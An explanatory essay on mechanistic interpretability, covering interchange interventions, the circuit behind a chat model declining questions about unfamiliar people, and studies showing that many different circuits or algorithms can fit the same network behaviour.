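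Interchange has two advantages over simpler methods. First, it tests whether the network uses the information at a location. A probe, which is a small model trained to read some property from activations, can succeed on information that the network never uses. In the adding network, a probe might recover $z$ from the activation at $L$ because the two are correlated. But if the output after a swap never depends on the second input's $z$, the network isn't using $L$ to carry it. Second, the inserted activation comes from a real run, so it lies within the location's normal range. This largely meets Craver and colleagues' matching condition, though the combination of the new activation with the rest of the run may still be unusual.

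Results on less artificial tasks are rarely perfect. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT got 88% right on a hard test, and interchange showed that it partly followed the step-by-step logic used to generate the correct answers. A different type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

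*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that mediation analysis, whether it uses ablation or interchange, is a special case of causal abstraction in which the simple causal model has three variables: an input, an intermediate variable and an output. The three-digit example is a stricter test because it also specifies what the intermediate variable represents and how the network combines it with the rest.

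### Why a model declines questions about strangers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied several of these ideas to the tendency of chat assistants to decline a question instead of guessing. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a sports figure. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Given an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport outside the chat format, the model completed it with "Pickleball".

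Pretraining should produce the guess, since ordinary text usually continues a sentence of that kind with a sport. Developers then train the assistant not to guess. The regularity to explain is that, within a conversation, the model tends to decline when it doesn't recognise a person and answer when it does.

The researchers looked for a candidate mechanism using a method from a companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLP layers, with 30 million features, and traced which features raised or lowered the activation of others on a particular prompt. The resulting graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model.

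In the proposed mechanism, the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant switch on a group of "can't answer" features. A name also tends to switch on "unknown name" features, which also promote declining. If the model recognises the person, "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit both groups, and the model answers.

In simplified form, let $d$ be the strength of the default, $k$ the activity of the "known" features and $g$ how strongly they inhibit. The activity of the "can't answer" features is then

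$$c = \max(0,\ d - gk)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d = 10$, $g = 1$ and the model declines to answer whenever $c$ is above 5. For a stranger, $k = 0$ and $c = 10$, so it declines. For Michael Jordan, $k = 10$ and $c = 0$, so it answers. For a half-familiar name, $k = 6$ and $c = 4$, so it also answers. The formula doesn't include whether the model has learned the particular fact the user wants. The mechanism therefore predicts that the model will invent answers about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has learned little.

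Lindsey and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing features in the real model:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen the "known" features | The model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit the "known answer" features | It sometimes gave a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate the "unknown name" features | It did not decline |
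| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers | Strengthen the "known answer" features | It made up an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit the "known" features | It eventually declined |

Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, is an intermediate case between familiar and unfamiliar names. Without any intervention, the model credited him with a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

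These results also bear on whether the "known" features represent familiarity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for a representation: the activations must carry the information, the model must use it, and the activations must be able to misrepresent it. The features were active for Jordan and not for Batson, inhibiting them changed the answers, and strengthening them made the model treat strangers as familiar. The evidence therefore fits all three criteria, at least on these prompts.

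It is less clear how much of the behaviour the mechanism explains. Activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model more likely to decline, but it wasn't enough to overcome whatever supported the answer about Jordan. Most of the other interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their explanation is incomplete. The strength of the interventions is also a problem for the matching condition, since the experiments show what the features can do under strong intervention, which may differ from what they do on the original prompts.

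Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They found its graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Holding earlier layers fixed, as the method does, also guarantees some of the interventions' effects on other features. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which the method cannot guarantee.

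The Karpathy case illustrates the predicted failure well but is only modest evidence for it. Made-up citations were a familiar problem before anyone traced the circuit, and the study examined only one of them. A stronger test would measure the "known" features for several hundred names, predict from them which questions the model will answer wrongly, and only then ask the questions.

Work on other models suggests that recognising a subject, knowing about it and deciding to answer can occur separately. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that steering these features still worked in Arabic when the model had its facts wrong, as when it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. This fits a mechanism that responds to familiarity rather than truth. *Abstention geometry* finds that Llama 3.1 8B clearly represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is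 separate from the model's tendency to decline, so a probe for answerability would poorly predict whether the model declines.

### What a claim of stability adds

Explaining why the model declined to name Batkin's sport does not explain why it reliably declines questions about strangers. For that, researchers would need to state which questions the mechanism is meant to cover, then test a sample of them without picking the ones where the explanation works. The sample should include rare real names, invented names that resemble famous ones, other languages, and questions about places or books. Researchers should measure the share of cases in which the same features account for the answer, because a model could decline every question but use different mechanisms for different kinds.

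The explanation should also state where the behaviour will fail, and it should be hard to adjust after the fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, express this as a balance between fit and complexity:

$$\text{score} = \log(\text{probability of the data given the explanation}) - \text{complexity}$$

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this score. Suppose researchers respond to the failed intervention by adding that the account of unknown names doesn't apply to very famous people. If this exception takes 15 bits to state but improves the fit by only 5 bits, the score falls by 10, and they should treat the failed intervention as evidence against the account. The exception could be worth keeping if it also correctly explained enough other cases to improve the fit by more than 15 bits.

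Finally, an explanation of stability should identify what keeps the mechanism working. In Haiku, the conversation format helps by activating the "can't answer" features, and without it the model guesses. Long conversations can shift a model away from its usual character, so researchers could also test whether the default weakens over hundreds of turns.

Other kinds of disturbance need other experiments. Researchers would test whether the behaviour survives damage by removing the "can't answer" features and checking whether something else still produced the apology, as self-repair makes possible. They would test whether it survives further training by training the model on new material and tracking both the features and the behaviour. A mechanism stays in place while the weights are fixed, but once they change, its survival depends on whether the new training rewards it, is neutral towards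 it or works against it. A study of one commercial model also can't show whether the same mechanism would form again from a different seed.

### Testing an account of origin

Craver and colleagues use the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between constitutive explanations, which describe a thing's parts, and etiological ones, which describe its past causes. An origin explanation for a network is etiological, so interventions on the finished model can't test it.

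The direct test is to change something in training, such as the data, the architecture or the weight decay, and see whether the mechanism still forms. The researchers need to measure the mechanism as well as the behaviour, because there are four possible results. For example, suppose they remove one kind of text from the training data:

| Behaviour | Mechanism | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still appears | Still forms | The text was not needed |
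| Disappears | Does not form | The text was needed for the mechanism |
| Still appears | Does not form | The network learned another way to do it |
| Disappears | Still forms | The behaviour also depends on something else that the text taught |

Each reading assumes a fair comparison. A model trained on less text might fail for that reason alone, so researchers should also train a model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. They should repeat the training with several random seeds, since some mechanisms fail to form in some runs whatever the data. The retraining experiments on copying heads and the experiments in which gates removed attention sinks come closest to this standard. In both, researchers changed a suspected cause and the mechanism mostly failed to appear.

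For the unknown-people case, the evidence about where the behaviour came from is weaker. The contrast between "Pickleball" and the apology fits the view that fine-tuning added the default, but it compares two prompts given to the same finished model. A proper test would fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, with examples of declining to answer in the training data for only one copy. If the link from the conversation format to the "can't answer" features formed in both copies, those examples would not explain it.

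In a related hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate harms, which fine-tuning then connects to a general feature for harmful requests. They found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionary on pretraining text alone, whereas features for particular kinds of harm were mostly active on such text. Retraining the model with some of those harms left out of fine-tuning would show whether the general feature still covers them.

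The function of a mechanism's parts may also depend on the mechanism's history. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the argument that training gives internal states a function by selecting those that help the model predict. On this view, if a "known entity" feature activates for a person the model does not recognise, that activation is an error. An ablation can show what a component does now, but not whether training preserved it for that effect.

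### Is prediction and control enough?

Hardly any explanation of a network meets all these standards, though the one for modular addition comes close. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful results on particular safety tasks. On the pragmatic view, researchers who can predict a behaviour and change it when necessary don't need to understand the whole mechanism.

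There is a good case for not requiring a complete explanation. Activation capping reduced harmful replies although nobody fully understands how the Assistant character works. Complete explanations may also be too large to use, since Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple responses involve an overwhelming number of interacting causes. There is also no fixed standard of completeness. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and think that the right level of description depends on whether the goal is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough for steering, but a guarantee about a critical system would require a much more precise one.

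Prediction and control are only known to work on the kinds of input that someone has tried. Suppose a developer tests an assistant with questions about famous athletes and invented names. It answers correctly about the athletes and declines to answer about the invented names, so the rule "it answers when it knows" predicts every result. The rule fails for half-familiar names, but the developer couldn't learn this from the test. Even an incomplete account of the mechanism would give the developer reason to expect the failure, because it would show that the assistant's decision depends on whether it recognises the name rather than on whether it knows the answer.

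More varied testing can find the same failure without an account of the mechanism, as it did for invented citations. But such an account, if correct, can also show where to look next, including in areas where nobody has yet noticed a problem. A partial account can give false confidence, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method is only slight evidence that the model is safe.

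Experiments could test part of this disagreement. *Evaluating Explanations* treats success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was formed as a virtue in its own right, and usefulness on practical tasks as one form of that virtue. One group of researchers could predict a model's failures on new inputs from its past behaviour, while another predicted them from a proposed mechanism. Both groups would have the same budget and make their predictions before seeing the inputs. If the group using the mechanism did no better, the mechanism would have added little to predicting failures, even if it were true.

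## When several circuits or algorithms fit the same behaviour

More than one proposed mechanism can pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of values for its parameters, and some interpretability researchers now ask whether explanations are identifiable too. An explanation is non-identifiable if an incompatible one meets the agreed standards equally well.

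### Two circuits for one logic gate

The logic gate XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it with four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x-y), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(y-x), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x+y)$$

The output neuron computes $h_1 + h_2 + h_4 - 2h_3$, and the network answers 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Input $(x, y)$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_4 - 2h_3$ | Full network | Answer |
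|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute "$x$ but not $y$" and "$y$ but not $x$", while $h_3$ and $h_4$ compute "both" and "at least one". Either pair gives all the right answers without the other. Two researchers could therefore each report a circuit that reproduces the network perfectly, and the two circuits would share no hidden neurons and follow different algorithms.

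Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. If only $h_1$ and $h_2$ remain, the output neuron could be computing whether at least one of them is active or whether exactly one is. Both interpretations fit because the two are never active together.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR.

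They distinguish two ways to search for an explanation. Researchers can start with the location, by finding a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then working out which logic gate each neuron computes. Or they can start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Each search has two steps, and uniqueness failed at all four:

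| Search | Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | Is there only one circuit? | 85 circuits made no errors |
| Location first | Does each circuit have only one reading? | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| Algorithm first | Does only one algorithm fit? | Both algorithms tested fitted perfectly |
| Algorithm first | Does it fit in only one place? | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms |

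The location-first search gave 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search could have found more than it did, because the researchers here tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas that this network's depth allows.

These totals overstate how many fundamentally different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and they count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection. But different algorithms also got perfect scores, so the tests do not identify a single explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either.

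When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the location-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from these results alone.

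### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the question in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five words again. The model had to supply the target. Induction heads perform this task, and the rule is the same whichever words appear.

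The researchers varied only how common the words were in the pretraining data. They used four frequency groups and a control group that mixed all four, and drew three sets of prompts from each of the five groups. They ran ACDC on every set with each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC is an automatic method that tests the connections between heads and MLP layers one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a prompt that lacks the repetition, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes.

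The circuits were good by the usual standards. In models above 70 million parameters, each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any one of the 75 circuits left accuracy below 0.5%. They also differed in structure. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. The overlap between circuits from different frequency groups averaged 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest.

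Some of these differences looked like specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were slightly bigger than circuits for common ones. In the largest model, the rare-word circuits scored 92% on common words, while the common-word circuits scored only 72% on rare ones. A researcher could easily conclude that the model uses extra components to copy rare words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five groups as a core and added the connections found in only one group. If those extra connections were specialised, they should mainly help with words from their own group. The researchers measured

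$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other groups}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the circuit's own group}}$$

In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own group and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

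The extra connections were not essential either. A larger core of connections found in at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Only about 1% of the connections specific to one group appeared in all three of that group's circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but do the same job.

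They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different frequency groups. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same group. But the swaps worked best late in the network, where the stream may already contain the answer, so this is weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

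The pattern also appeared in a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and the shared core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so that part of the first result seems specific to copying.

### Testing connections or whole components

Earlier studies could have missed this because of how they scored circuits. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and replaces the signal on the other nine. Source-level evaluation, which is more common, keeps all ten because the head belongs to the circuit.

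Source-level evaluation includes the effects of connections that the discovery method rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections found in all five groups, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. These shared connections therefore seem to be almost the whole mechanism under source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation shows that they are clearly incomplete, and researchers can then discover that several different sets of extra connections supply what is missing.

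### What the method could have detected

A method that never finds real specialisation would also have produced these results. The researchers therefore built a task that required two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a fixed table it had memorised. Seven of the ten transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP layers.

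The circuit method detected the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same rule. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of about −6%. The method can distinguish mechanisms that differ this much, but two mechanisms in a pretrained model might be much harder to separate.

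It could still have missed finer kinds of specialisation. It keeps or discards a connection for all token positions together, so it cannot tell whether rare and common words use the same connection at different positions. It also cannot separate different features inside one head or MLP layer. It could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own group only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

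Word frequency did affect when the models settled on their final prediction. They did so 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common ones. The researchers don't know why.

### Circuits that do not agree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis instead of the input and reached a less reassuring result. Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit that completes sentences with names, using 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the work was spread.

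The statement differed between the two circuits in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced the disagreement to 27%. The typical pair shared 4% of its connections, and functional agreement between circuits was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.015). In the copying study, by contrast, paired circuits matched on whether the answer was right for 78–93% of prompts, except in the smallest model.

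The two studies may differ mainly in how good their circuits were. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections out of a possible 32,491, and the scoring rule behind about half of them rejected almost nothing. Mahale also used faster methods that estimate each connection's importance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one such method at the same circuit sizes, it recovered at most 15% of accuracy in models above 70 million parameters. Poor circuits can disagree even when there aren't several good explanations. But an analyst who accepted the default settings might not know whether their circuit was good or poor.

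*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) also provides evidence at the level of single neurons. Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a question about the first step usually made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

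Two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Copying in activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of the subsets may be different ways to disrupt an answer rather than to produce it.

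### When any algorithm fits any network

An algorithm-first search needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The simplest map assigns each variable its own set of neurons. Researchers often also allow linear maps, which can match a variable to a set of directions spread over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task.

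The proof requires that the possible inputs can be listed, different inputs always produce different activations, every layer can lead to every output, the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps, and the network solves the task. It shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers could find it from limited data.

Suppose the network that adds three digits computes $x + y$ first, but a researcher believes that it computes $x + z$. Each of the 1,000 inputs produces its own activation vector, so a sufficiently complicated map can label each vector with the value of $x + z$ for its input. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and swaps in the value of $x + z$ from (2, 5, 9), which is 11. The hypothesis predicts $11 + 2 = 13$. To finish the swap, the map must turn the new label back into activations, and it can return a vector that makes the network output 13. The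 test then succeeds because of the map, even though the network never adds $x$ and $z$.

In experiments, complicated maps fitted networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as maps and reached over 80% interchange accuracy on an untrained network for a task about matching pairs, and 100% on untrained language models for the name-completion task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the models' real performance much more closely, rising as training progressed.

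The complicated maps had low interchange accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during fitting, even though the maps had succeeded on other sentences with familiar names.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but without some restriction on the map, a perfect fit is meaningless. They advise using a linear map if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity case by case. They know of no principled rule for this.

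### Restricting the map

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument earlier in philosophy. They argued that if implementation is defined loosely enough, physical systems implement computations so easily that saying they do is uninformative. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) draw this connection in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and reply by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense under any map, because the map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that a good explanation needs a more restricted map, one that helps predict what the network will do on new inputs.

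One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Another checks the first pair and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of the second circuit checks the second pair by itself, but a map can reconstruct that check from the first pair's result and the final answer, because the second pair matches exactly when those two agree. Under this map, the second circuit implements the first.

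Suppose the second pair, which used to be faces, now consists of arrows. If a network has a part that compares the second pair, it may only need to feed the arrows into that part to get the answer right. There is no reason to expect this if the comparison exists only in the researcher's map. Geiger and colleagues therefore want variables that are part of how the system itself works and learns, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

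Requiring maps to be linear may not restrict them enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further precautions: giving each variable its own parts of the system, checking for influences the map leaves out, and changing several variables at once. These make contrived maps less likely to pass but do not rule them out.

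### What to count as the mechanism

One response is to treat the whole class of interchangeable circuits as the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that recur in most runs. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) extends the idea to models of about a billion parameters from different families. It compares these models to vertebrates and octopuses, which use different proteins to see, and recommends studying how the class of solutions is organised.

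It is still unclear whether such a class corresponds to several complete pathways inside the model, as in the XOR example, or to one mechanism that the discovery method extracts differently each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues have good evidence that extraction is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job. They have not shown that the model contains independent pathways, although self-repair makes this plausible.

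Researchers can also describe the mechanism at a coarser level, where the differences disappear. In the copying study, 85–100% of the standard copying mechanism lay in the connections common to all frequency groups, so the description "previous-token heads feed induction heads" holds for circuits that differ in hundreds of connections. But coarser descriptions are not always stable. Mahale's coarsest description of the model named only early, middle or late layers, and it still differed for 57% of pairs.

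Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic view that several explanations can coexist if each is useful for its purpose. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison works for circuits only if they also make the same predictions wherever someone intends to use them.

### When the difference matters

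The two circuits for XOR agree on all four ordinary inputs, but not on these:

| Input $(x, y)$ | Answer from $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Answer from $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Full network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each circuit gets one of the two inputs wrong, so neither fully explains the network. The network adds the contributions of both, and a researcher who accepted only one would mispredict the network's behaviour outside the usual range.

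The choice can also matter when someone changes the network but not the inputs. If someone deleted $h_1$ and $h_2$, for example, the network could still compute XOR for every ordinary input using the other pair. Knowing just one of the circuits would be enough for a developer who only wanted to know whether the network could compute XOR.

If the candidates agree on all inputs of the usual kind, testing more of those inputs cannot show which candidate is right. Researchers could not distinguish the bracket networks that counted from those that checked nesting until they tried strings such as ))((. To choose an input like that, researchers need at least two candidates described precisely enough to show where they disagree.
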